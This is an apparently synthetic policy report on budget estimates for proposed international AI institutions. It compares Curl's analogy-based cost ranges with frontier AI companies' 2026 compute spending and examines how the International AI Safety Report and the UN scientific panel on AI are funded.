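# Budget figures proposed for international AI institutions and their assumptions

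## What a budget figure for an AI institution has to cover

International AI institutions are bodies through which several governments study, test, regulate or build artificial intelligence (AI) together. A few exist, but most are still proposals that borrow heavily from older organisations. Some advocates want a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Others want inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or a shared laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre. Published budget figures range from a few million dollars a year for a panel to €31.5 billion for a European "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory with its own large computing capacity.

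These figures are hard to compare directly because they cover different work over different periods, some leave out costs that others include, and some describe money that nobody has yet promised. Many proposals have no figure at all. Curl (2024) observed in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that advocates often neglect funding, even though some call for more than $100 billion in total.

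### What the body would do

A panel that assesses the science needs expert authors, a small secretariat, and money for travel and meetings. The IPCC runs on about $10 million a year, partly because its authors are volunteers. Curl doubts that an AI panel could copy this. AI research moves faster than the IPCC's reporting cycle of five to seven years, and climate experts already call the volunteer system "intense, stressful, and unsustainable". An AI panel would probably have to pay its authors, so its budget would need to include their pay.

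Testing models requires scarcer staff, because AI companies compete for the same skills. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities or faults in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They also need compute, meaning the computing power for training, running or testing models and the chips that supply it. The amount is modest by industry standards, since research on risks often requires only enough to test existing models and fine-tune them (adjust them with some extra training), which takes far less compute than training a new model from scratch.

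A verification body checks whether the parties to an AI agreement keep it. It pays for inspectors, travel, secure premises and instruments, and its costs grow with the number of sites and companies it monitors. Curl estimated that around 40 companies were developing the most capable models, so an agreement confined to them would need far fewer inspectors than one covering every developer. Curl also thought money was a smaller obstacle than getting the few countries that dominate the supply of AI chips to hand control to a common agency, which they have little reason to do.

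Sharing compute means buying or renting AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs) and giving researchers or poorer countries time on them. Hardware and electricity then cost more than salaries. If users lack reliable internet access, the institution may have to pay for that too, which quickly raises the total. A laboratory that builds models needs all of this, plus compute for training runs and researchers to design them. Its cost depends mostly on how close its models are meant to come to the most advanced ones.

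### Capital cost, running cost and staff

Capital cost is one-off spending on chips, networks and buildings, while running cost is recurring spending on staff, energy, maintenance and services. S&P Global (2026) estimated the capital cost of a large computing facility, as of September 2025, at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt of electrical power it can draw. Operating the site for 15 to 20 years adds to this cost.

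A budget can include the cost of chips in the year they are bought or spread it over the years they are used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and finances of the AI industry, explains that a company pays for equipment upfront but deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation over the equipment's life. An institution could likewise correctly present a $500 million cluster of chips as $500 million in its first year or as $100 million in each of five years.

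Renting turns capital cost into running cost. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. The price of renting depends heavily on the length of the contract. As Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A public body funded one year at a time would find it hard to sign long contracts, so it might well pay the higher price.

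Staff budgets count people in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time for a year, so two half-time inspectors make one FTE. A budget needs to use the all-in cost of staff, which adds benefits, office space, equipment and administration to salary. If an evaluator earns $150,000 and these extras come to $100,000, the all-in cost is $250,000, and a budget that multiplies headcount by salary alone is 40% too low.

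### Where the money comes from and how firm it is

Assessed contributions are payments that members of an international body must make under a formula. The International Maritime Organization charges each member by the tonnage of its merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization by its share of international trade, so states that benefit more pay more. For a joint AI laboratory, Curl suggests charging members by their number of researchers. At CERN, where Italians make up 16.1% of personnel and Germans 9.3%, such a formula would charge Italy more than Germany despite Germany's larger economy. Assessed contributions are the steadiest kind of funding, but governments dislike recurring bills they do not control, and members in financial trouble may still fail to pay. When Greece struggled to pay its CERN fees in 2011, during its sovereign debt crisis, CERN agreed to a new payment plan that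 temporarily suspended them.

Voluntary contributions are payments that a state, foundation or company chooses to make and can stop. They supply over 75% of the World Health Organization's annual budget and supplied 95% of the International Organization for Migration's in 2024. Donors can also earmark them for specific purposes. Some observers suspected that the World Health Organization hesitated to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. Curl concludes that an AI body should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution. This matters most for a verification body, because its findings are bound to anger some of its funders.

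In-kind contributions are staff, premises, computing or other help given in place of money. They usually aren't part of the cash budget, so the cash figure understates what the work costs. The unpaid work of IPCC authors is a large contribution of this kind. Some bodies also earn income. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of standards.

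It also matters whether the money has been requested, pledged, appropriated or spent, because one project can have quite different totals at each stage. A request is the sum an advocate or minister asks for. A pledge is a public promise of money by a government, company or foundation. An appropriation is legal authority to spend, which a legislature usually grants by vote, and spending begins only after that.

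Multi-year commitments can also be mistaken for current spending in company accounts, on a larger scale. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion by early November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure over roughly two decades. Its total operating expenses for the third quarter were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the company would take almost 13 years to spend the amount it has committed.

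### Three ways of making an estimate

One way to estimate a budget is by analogy, from what existing bodies with similar functions spend. Curl did this with 20 international organisations. Real budgets include costs a planner would forget, but the functions are only roughly alike, so the estimate can be too high or too low. The IPCC's budget is probably too low for an AI panel that must pay its authors and publish more often. The global health funds' budgets may be too high for a body that spreads the benefits of AI, because those funds buy vaccines and diagnostic equipment, while subsidising access to an existing model can cost much less.

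A bottom-up estimate lists tasks, staff and equipment and prices each. Curl applies the method to income. If about 45 companies each paid some $200,000 a year for a compulsory audit, the body would collect $9 million, which Curl rounds to $10 million. The main advantage of this method is that a reader who thinks $200,000 is too low can change it and redo the sum. Errors are easy to miss in the quantities and in whatever the planner left off the list. For example, an evaluation budget based on ten models a year is half what is needed if twenty appear.

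The last method is to price the same computing capacity that the leading companies have. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. At the capital cost that S&P Global estimated, a public laboratory would need about $48 billion to $57 billion to build as much. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, and ten gigawatts would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. The budget therefore depends heavily on which year's capacity the laboratory aims to match. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If fourfold growth continued, a laboratory that planned to match the leader's current compute budget but took two years to open would start with a sixteenth of the leader's budget at that time.

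Curl suspected that matching the private sector "just might not be achievable" and preferred the narrower aim of providing enough compute for good research outside industry. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, was then spending $30 million a year on computing. That budget can support useful open research, but it could not train a rival to the models that companies now sell.

### Comparing a total with a yearly budget

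A hypothetical evaluation office employs 60 people at an all-in cost of $250,000 each, or $15 million a year. A hypothetical computing centre has a budget of $600 million over three years, with $510 million for chips and a building and $30 million a year for electricity, maintenance and 40 staff.

The centre's headline figure is 40 times the office's, but it covers three years. At $200 million a year, the centre's budget is about 13 times the office's. If the chips and the building last five years, the centre's yearly cost is $132 million ($102 million of depreciation and $30 million of running cost), or about nine times the office's. The centre would have fewer staff than the office. Its funding needs would also vary from year to year. It could run on $30 million in its fourth year, but would need hundreds of millions again when the chips wear out.

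This report gives each figure in its original currency and period, followed by the yearly equivalent, which is the total divided by the number of years it covers. The estimated budget of the US National AI Research Resource, a programme of shared computing for researchers, was $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Figures stay in their original currency because converting them at a later exchange rate can make an unchanged budget seem to grow. The yearly equivalent is only an average, and the actual amount may vary from year to year. Where a source separates capital from running costs, it is better to keep them apart.

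The word "year" needs care because a company's fiscal year can differ from the calendar year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's capital spending as about $170 billion for calendar 2026 and $45.2 billion for the company's "first quarter", which runs from July to September.

### What the frontier spends in 2026

Anthropic published detailed accounts before its stock-market listing in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from testimony by its president and from press reports, including Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles quarterly capital spending by the four largest builders of data centres and the companies' own guidance for the year.

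| Company | Sum and period | What it covers | Yearly equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | nearly $10 billion, third quarter | Compute and infrastructure | close to $40 billion | You |
| Anthropic | $17.5 billion, third quarter | All operating expenses | $70 billion | Nolan |
| OpenAI | $50 billion, 2026 (forecast) | Compute | $50 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | about $23.5 billion, third quarter | Operating costs (revenue of $10 billion plus a loss of $13.5 billion) | $94 billion | Dina |
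| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion, 2026 (guidance) | Capital spending | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |

Adding the rows together would count some spending twice, because Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its compute bill and their capital spending partly pay for the same machines. Some of the builders' compute also serves purposes other than frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with much of the rest going to cloud customers and to systems that recommend advertisements and videos.

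Multiplying one quarter by four also overstates the calendar year when spending is rising this fast. Anthropic's compute cost around $3 billion in the first quarter and, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), $5.6 billion in the second. Adding the third quarter brings the nine-month total to less than $19 billion, so the full year will probably fall well short of $40 billion. The companies' own forecasts are unreliable too. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put OpenAI's expected cash burn (cash going out minus cash coming in) roughly 80% above its earlier forecast.

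Anthropic spent about $110 million a day on compute in the third quarter. At that rate, the IPCC's annual budget would last a little over two hours, and the $433 million yearly equivalent for the National AI Research Resource would last about four days. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent that same $433 million on compute.

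## Estimates taken from the budgets of existing organisations

In the October 2024 estimate by analogy, Curl sorted 20 prominent international organisations by function and estimated, for each group, a range of yearly costs for an AI body doing similar work. The functions come from *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and distinguishes seven models of institution. Curl uses six, apparently because "political coordination" combines two of the review's models, norm-setting and policy coordination.

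| Function | Cost per year | Bodies and programmes that Curl compares |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5–50 million | IPCC |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | British and American AI safety institutes |
| Standards enforcement | $50–500 million | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Crisis response | $100 million–$1 billion | World Health Organization |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | CERN, International Space Station, US National AI Research Resource |
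| Benefit sharing | $1–10 billion | Gavi (vaccines), Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) |

The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, so the choice of function affects the budget far more than any detail of staffing does.

### What would make an AI body cost more or less

Curl's budget range for a scientific panel starts at $5 million, half the IPCC's budget, even though Curl expects an AI panel to cost more than the IPCC. By that reasoning, the range should start above $10 million.

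The panel's budget also depends heavily on what it produces. Maas and Villalobos describe a plan by Kemp and colleagues for a panel that would publish a broad assessment every three years, with quick reports on special issues in between. Mulgan and colleagues want a Global AI Observatory that would also keep a database of incidents and a register of important AI systems, and help countries draft laws. Both count as scientific consensus-building, but the observatory would need permanent technical staff. Curl adds that forecasts about AI are much more subjective than climate projections, and that more funding would not change this.

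For political coordination, governments can avoid most of the cost of a central body by forming a network of their national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Each government decides what its own institute does and how much to spend on it, so the cost falls on national budgets. When Curl wrote, the British institute had a budget of £100 million (about $132 million) and the American one $10 million. The network lacked formal procedures for coordination, and Curl doubted that more money would help introduce them, because the obstacles were geopolitical.

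Enforcing standards would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, which only a few countries build, because many companies, research groups and governments develop AI models. Rules confined to the 40 or so leading companies would be cheaper to enforce, though Curl warns that they might protect those companies from new competitors. Another option is to control the specialised hardware, which comes mainly from companies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

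Curl's example of a crisis is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. A similar failure could occur if hospitals, banks and public services all relied on the same AI model. Other possible crises include large cyberattacks and biological weapons designed with AI. A single body with expertise in all of these would be expensive, but Curl would give part of the money to existing organisations such as the World Health Organization, which already knows how to handle disease outbreaks. The range of $100 million to $1 billion therefore includes the cost of expanding them.

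The estimate for joint research has the opposite problem to the one for the scientific panel. The range starts at $1 billion a year, but Curl's more modest examples, the US National AI Research Resource and the Allen Institute for AI's computing, cost well under that. Curl also expects an institution that studied only the risks of AI to cost less than a full "CERN for AI". The range seems to describe a large shared laboratory, even though Curl considers a smaller programme more realistic.

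The range for benefit sharing may be too high as well, since Gavi and the Global Fund have to buy medical supplies and an AI body would not. Companies may also refuse to share much, because they worry that others will use access to their models to train competing models. A body without access to the best models on acceptable terms would have less to spend money on.

### How well the method works

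A tenfold range can show roughly what kind of commitment a government would be making, but it is too wide to serve as a budget. An enforcement body with $50 million a year would be very different from one with $500 million. Curl calls the existing budgets "imperfect proxies" and offers them as a general reference.

The sample is also small, with twenty organisations spread over six functions. That leaves three or four for each, so one unusual budget can shift the whole range for a function. Maas and Villalobos list 35 commonly cited examples and 24 neglected ones, almost three times as many as Curl used. A sample of prominent organisations leaves out bodies that governments closed or never funded properly, and those it includes are probably larger than average.

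Some of these organisations perform more than one of the six functions. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, but it also helps countries to use nuclear technology in energy, farming and medicine. Its total budget is therefore higher than the cost of inspections alone. The total would be a better guide for an AI agency that was also meant to offer help in return for inspections.

An existing organisation's cash budget can also understate what an AI body would need. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions to a trust fund, and its budget document for its 2025 session separately acknowledges a "generous in-kind contribution" from Peru, which hosted the meeting. An AI panel without such hosts would need more cash for the same work. Higher pay would also raise the budget. If salaries take up 60% of an organisation's budget and AI specialists cost twice as much as its present staff, an AI body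 with the same headcount would need a budget 60% larger.

The most serious weakness is that a budget records what members agreed to pay, which may be much less than the work requires. In *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*, the IAEA's director general kept to "zero real growth", meaning the budget could rise only with prices, while referring to member states' increasing demands. The people who approve such budgets represent the governments that pay. According to the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2024), which reviews management across the UN system, the governing bodies of the IAEA and the International Maritime Organization examine the budgets themselves instead of using small expert groups. The inspectors recommended that both organisations involve delegates with relevant expertise.

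An existing organisation's budget may be much smaller than the amount it needs for its tasks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the operational budget of the American AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $15 million. It estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the government's AI Action Plan. If the think tank is right, an estimate based on the center's actual budget would be less than a fifth of the amount needed for those tasks.

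Curl's view that politics is often a bigger obstacle than money applies beyond enforcement. People assume that an international body would succeed if it had more resources, and they overlook a lack of political will or the fear that sensitive information will leak. Later events fit this view. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together with companies and civil society. As the title indicates, the forum did not bring the two leading AI powers closer together.

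The argument is convincing for coordination and enforcement but less so for joint research, where Curl accepts that some projects might be too expensive even for several countries acting together. The top of that range, $10 billion, is about five days of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. If governments keep an organisation's budget low because they do not want it to be powerful, an estimate based on that budget will understate the function's cost.

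### What audit fees would cover

The compulsory audits that Curl proposes would bring in $9 million a year, at about $200,000 for each of about 45 companies. That would cover 18% of the smallest enforcement budget in Curl's range and 1.8% of the largest. A share of 18% is not unusual for an international organisation. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, got 20.9% of its 2024 budget from publication sales, radio filing fees and similar charges.

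The same $9 million would exceed the smallest budget for a scientific panel and cover 18% of the largest, although a panel would have no audits to sell. It would cover 1.8% to 18% of a budget for political coordination, 0.9% to 9% of one for crisis response, and 0.09% to 0.9% of one for joint research and benefit sharing.

Higher fees are possible. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. If each of the 45 companies paid that much, the body would collect $99 million, nearly twice the lower end of the enforcement range and a fifth of the upper end. Funding the whole body would require a fee of between $1.1 million and $11.1 million per company. Anthropic spent about the higher amount on compute every two and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026, but that fee could be a heavy burden for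 the smallest of the 45 companies. A fee that rose with revenue or compute would avoid this.

These sums are gross income. Curl's $200,000 reflects a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an AI audit can cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the international body spent about as much on each audit as it charged, the fees would leave nothing for writing standards, investigating complaints or running an office. Governments would also have to make the audits compulsory by law before the body could count on any of this money.

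Charging for services is one of Curl's five funding principles. Most of the others also affect how much money a body needs or can use:

- Members in financial trouble should be able to delay payment, so the body needs a reserve. If members responsible for a tenth of a $200 million budget stopped paying for a year, the reserve would have to be $20 million.
- Core functions should survive the loss of all voluntary contributions. A $200 million body that relied on them as heavily as the World Health Organization does, for over 75% of its budget, could plan on less than $50 million for its core work.
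- Earmarked gifts need formal rules. They create extra work, since staff have to look after donors and report to them. Curl favours rules proposed by Kristina Daugirdas, which include a minimum number of donors for each project and a limit on any one donor's share. A body that followed them might have to refuse some money.

The remaining principle is that the formula for assessed contributions should match each member's interest in the work. This mainly affects how members divide the bill, but Curl would cap what any one member pays, and a low cap could reduce the total.

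### Which agency proposals give a figure

The UN AI Advisory Body, the secretary-general's expert group on AI, had a mandate to consider a new international agency. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), does not recommend one for the time being. Governments had shown little appetite for "an expensive new organization", but the chapter on a possible agency does not estimate its cost. The report instead proposes a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, with some staff on loan from other UN bodies. It gives no budget or headcount for the office. Any future budget would understate the office's cost unless it included the borrowed staff.

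According to the UN AI Advisory Body, a future agency could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate responses to emergencies and promote peaceful uses of AI. Curl's ranges for political coordination, enforcement and crisis response add up to $200 million to $2 billion a year. A programme to share the benefits of AI would add $1 billion to $10 billion. Adding the ranges together probably overstates the cost, because one agency could use the same offices and some of the same staff for several functions.

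*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization but gives no budget or headcount for it. The proposed design would keep the organisation's costs down. It would certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' aviation oversight. Countries that met its standards could refuse to import AI products from countries that did not, so the organisation would not have to enforce the rules itself. National regulators, funded from national budgets, would inspect the leading companies, partly to keep trade secrets from international staff.

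The organisation would inspect companies directly only when a government asked it to. Trager and colleagues expect this service to save smaller countries the expense of setting up a technical agency, updating it as standards change and protecting its data, but they do not estimate the saving. A planner making a bottom-up estimate from this design would need to know how many countries would join, how often the organisation would audit each one, how many people an audit would take and how many governments would ask for inspections.

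A body that inspected data centres would need many more people. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (Brundage, 2025) describes an agency that would know where the largest data centres were and visit them to check that no chips had gone missing. Its inspectors would also check that nobody was smuggling out model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and audit the AI systems at the site. Curl's range for standards enforcement covers both this agency and one that only certifies countries, which is partly why it has to be so wide.

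In 2026, OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). During the UN meetings in Geneva that July, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, urged governments to begin building an international agency. Membership would affect the cost of either plan, but Curl's ranges depend only on function. A forum for the main AI powers could manage with a smaller secretariat than an agency open to all 193 UN members.

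Two proposals that give figures are for research institutions. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) calls for an institute of roughly 14 resident scholars with about $12 million a year. The institute would develop basic concepts for governing AI, as researchers at the RAND Corporation did for nuclear strategy after the Second World War. The budget is about $857,000 per scholar a year, far more than one researcher would normally cost, so it presumably includes support staff, visitors and other expenses.

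The *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes a much larger joint venture of states and citizens to develop advanced AI under democratic control. Its initial endowment would be at least $15 billion, mainly from project finance. An endowment is hard to reconcile with project finance. An institution normally invests an endowment and spends the returns, which on $15 billion at 4% would be $600 million a year. Project finance is largely borrowed money, which the laboratory would have to repay from licences, infrastructure rental and other income. Spending the $15 billion over five years would provide $3 billion a year, well within Curl's range for joint research, but the laboratory would then need enough income to both repay its lenders and continue its work.

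## Who pays for the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Two groups of experts already assess the science of AI for governments. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report and pays most of its known costs. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 without giving it any new money, so it depends on existing UN staff and a few donors. Neither has a published total cost. The known contracts for the latest edition of the safety report come to about £780,000, far below the low end of Curl's range for a scientific panel, which is $5 million a year. But those contracts don't cover much of the work, because other employers pay the people who do it.

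### What Britain pays for the safety report

The report began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where, according to the UK government, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Britain chose the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. An interim report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, advised by a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

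Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, to produce the text. The first contract was worth £200,000 for the interim and final reports together, according to DSIT's contract notice, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). DSIT and Mila signed it in August 2024, three months after the interim report appeared.

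The second contract was worth £720,000. It required Mila to find, employ and pay the technical specialists who wrote the 2025/26 edition, along with designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). It ran from June 2025 to the end of March 2026, according to the award notice DSIT published in May 2025. Translation cost up to £62,820 more, under a separate contract with the language company Acolad (DSIT, 2025).

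The two contracts for the 2025/26 edition add up to £782,820, or roughly $1 million. The two-day Bletchley summit cost DSIT £27.7 million, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is about 35 times the total for the two contracts.

Mila's second contract was 3.6 times as large as its first. Extra output explains little of the increase, since the first contract covered an interim and a full report, and the second period produced a full report and two shorter updates. The first edition may have relied more on unpaid work or other funding. Whatever the reason, the later figure is the better starting point for budgeting a future edition.

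### What the British contracts leave out

The largest missing item is probably the secretariat, which sits in the UK's AI Security Institute. Its staff organise the review of drafts, among other things, and the institute pays them from its own budget. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the UK had commissioned the report and was providing "operational support through the Secretariat". DSIT has not published what that support costs. In the acknowledgements of the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the secretariat and writers thank individuals for comments, citation checks and copyediting, but give no costs.

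The contracts also cannot have paid all the experts for much of their time. If Mila had divided the whole £720,000 equally among 100 people, each would have received £7,200, enough for 12 days at £600 a day, and nothing would have been left for designers or proofreaders. The real division was surely less equal, and a core team of writers probably worked for months on full pay while most of the others contributed a few days at their employers' expense. Governments presumably paid for the time of their members on the advisory panel.

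### "Within existing resources"

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN General Assembly set its funding terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly asked the secretary-general to arrange support for the panel "within existing resources and mandates". It also encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, and wanted those contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". The same terms apply to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting at which the panel presents its report.

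Before the General Assembly votes on a resolution that needs new money, the secretary-general normally submits a statement of programme budget implications, which estimates the cost. In 2024, the UN prepared one, *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39*, for a smaller, 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. That panel was one of five disarmament measures that together needed nearly $800,000 for 2025, according to the United Nations' *Delegates in Fifth Committee Consider 2025 Programme Budget Implications of Draft Resolutions*.

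The AI panel seems to have had no such estimate. The UN's press summary of the meeting that created it, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, mentions none, although it reports a statement on who would pay for a trade conference in Geneva. Formally there was nothing to estimate, because the panel's support was to come from existing resources. In practice, this meant the ordinary salary budgets of several UN bodies, where governments cannot easily see the cost.

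At a press conference in February 2026, before the panel had met, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting read out the words about existing resources and told Secretary-General António Guterres that "there are no resources". The UN was then warning that it might run out of money in July, when the panel's first report was due. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" for a purpose of global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He also expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules so that the organization could carry on without major problems.

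Bryce-Pease then asked why the United States would pay. "Obligations are obligations," Guterres replied, but that answer doesn't indicate how much money the panel will have. Later that month, the United States strongly objected when the General Assembly voted to approve the panel, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

The existing resources were also shrinking. The secretary-general's revised proposal for 2026 would cut the UN's regular budget by 15.1%, to $3,238.2 million, and the number of posts by 18.8%, to 11,594, according to IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*.

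### The office behind the panel

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the panel's secretariat. It replaced the office of the secretary-general's technology envoy in 2025 and opened with fewer staff than Guterres had requested. The UN's budget advisory committee opposed ten new posts, from a director to an administrative assistant, and thought converting existing posts would "suffice for the initial operations". CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* reports that governments followed this advice.

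That decision came too early to account for the panel's needs. The estimates given to the committee covered only what the United Nations knew by 5 December 2024, almost nine months before governments agreed how the panel would work. The United Nations asked for more resources for ODET in its first budget proposal for 2026, but the secretary-general then lowered the requirements of Secretariat departments in the revised version.

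ODET has also received $4,389,264 from donors through one pooled fund, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UNODET*. That total built up over several years and covers more than AI. The McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists another $1 million for ODET in 2025, but that money was for plans for national or regional AI centres, not for the panel. ODET's income is therefore a poor guide to what the panel has to spend.

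### Donors without amounts

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first publication, names the panel's donors on its last page. The secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says the panel could not have done its work without them.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN listed the donors but gave no amounts, conditions or breakdown of cash and in-kind contributions. The General Assembly had asked for contributions to be made public "in the interest of full transparency". A list of names may satisfy the wording of that request, but it provides little transparency.

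One possible route for the money is the Digital Cooperation Fund, a pooled fund for several UN bodies. It has a programme for AI governance, and its annual report (Digital Cooperation Fund, 2026) includes a chapter on voluntary contributions for the panel and the dialogue. Germany had given the fund $753,086 in two instalments by the end of 2024 (UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*, 2025). It gave nothing in 2025 (UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*, 2026), so none of the German money in the fund by the end of that year was a response to the Assembly's appeal of August 2025. Japan is not in the fund's list of contributors.

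So the German and Japanese support probably arrived in 2026, went through another channel or was given in kind. The fund's larger donations don't help estimate the amounts. The Gates Foundation gave it $2 million over 2024 and 2025, and the Netherlands gave $1.08 million in 2024, but neither is on the panel's list. Spain's contribution may have included the panel's only in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid.

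### Borrowed staff and unpaid members

The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat, of whom nine work for ODET:

- one coordinator, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill
- three people for coordination and support
- two for fundraising and logistics
- three for communications

The other twelve came from elsewhere in the UN system. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Industrial Development Organization, the human rights office and the Department of Peace Operations. This list is incomplete, because three more UN departments helped prepare the report.

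Saving money was only one reason governments wanted a mixed secretariat. Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN bodies with overlapping AI mandates compete for a shrinking amount of donor money. Some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others. Member states did not want ODET to be the panel's only source of support, and they meant to limit the UN to administrative and logistical help.

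Borrowing staff from several employers spreads control, but makes the panel depend on all of them. If a rapporteur's organisation loses posts, the rapporteur may have to return to other work. The 2026 cuts apply directly to the UN Secretariat, which includes ODET, the human rights office and the Department of Peace Operations. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union have separate budgets and their own reasons to keep or recall people.

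The General Assembly did not provide for paying the 40 members. Between their first meeting in March 2026 and the report's publication on 1 July, they met once in person, for three days, and held over 60 online meetings. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly on 19 June that most members had two or three meetings a week. The panel worked in seven groups and held one weekly meeting for all members and another for a smaller editorial group.

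Twelve days before the panel's first report came out, its co-chair, Bengio, credited the Madrid meeting with much of the progress, including the creation of the editorial group, and asked governments for more money. "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please," he said, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). If flights, hotels and meals came to $4,000 a person, bringing together 40 members and ten staff would cost only $200,000.

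### What the donated time is worth

The following estimate is this report's own illustration of what the UN panel's preliminary report cost in working time. The number of people, the three days in Madrid and the length of the work (three months, or 13 weeks) come from the UN. The rest are assumptions:

- Each member spent one day a week on meetings, reading and drafting, plus the three days in Madrid and two days of travel. That makes 18 days.
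- Each member of staff spent half of their working time on the panel, or 32.5 days.
- A day of a member's time is worth $1,000, and a day of staff time $800. Over 220 working days these rates equal all-in costs of $220,000 and $176,000 a year.

| Group | People | Days each | Value per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 40 | 18 | $1,000 | $720,000 |
| Staff from other UN bodies | 12 | 32.5 | $800 | $312,000 |
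| ODET staff | 9 | 32.5 | $800 | $234,000 |
| All | 61 | | | $1,266,000 |

The total depends on how much time people gave. If members gave two days a week instead of one, it rises to about $1.8 million, and if they gave half a day, it falls to about $1 million. Full-time work by the staff would also bring it to about $1.8 million. Some of the staff time may not have been donated. If the donors paid for the three people from the United Nations University, for example, $78,000 of the total was cash spending rather than donated time.

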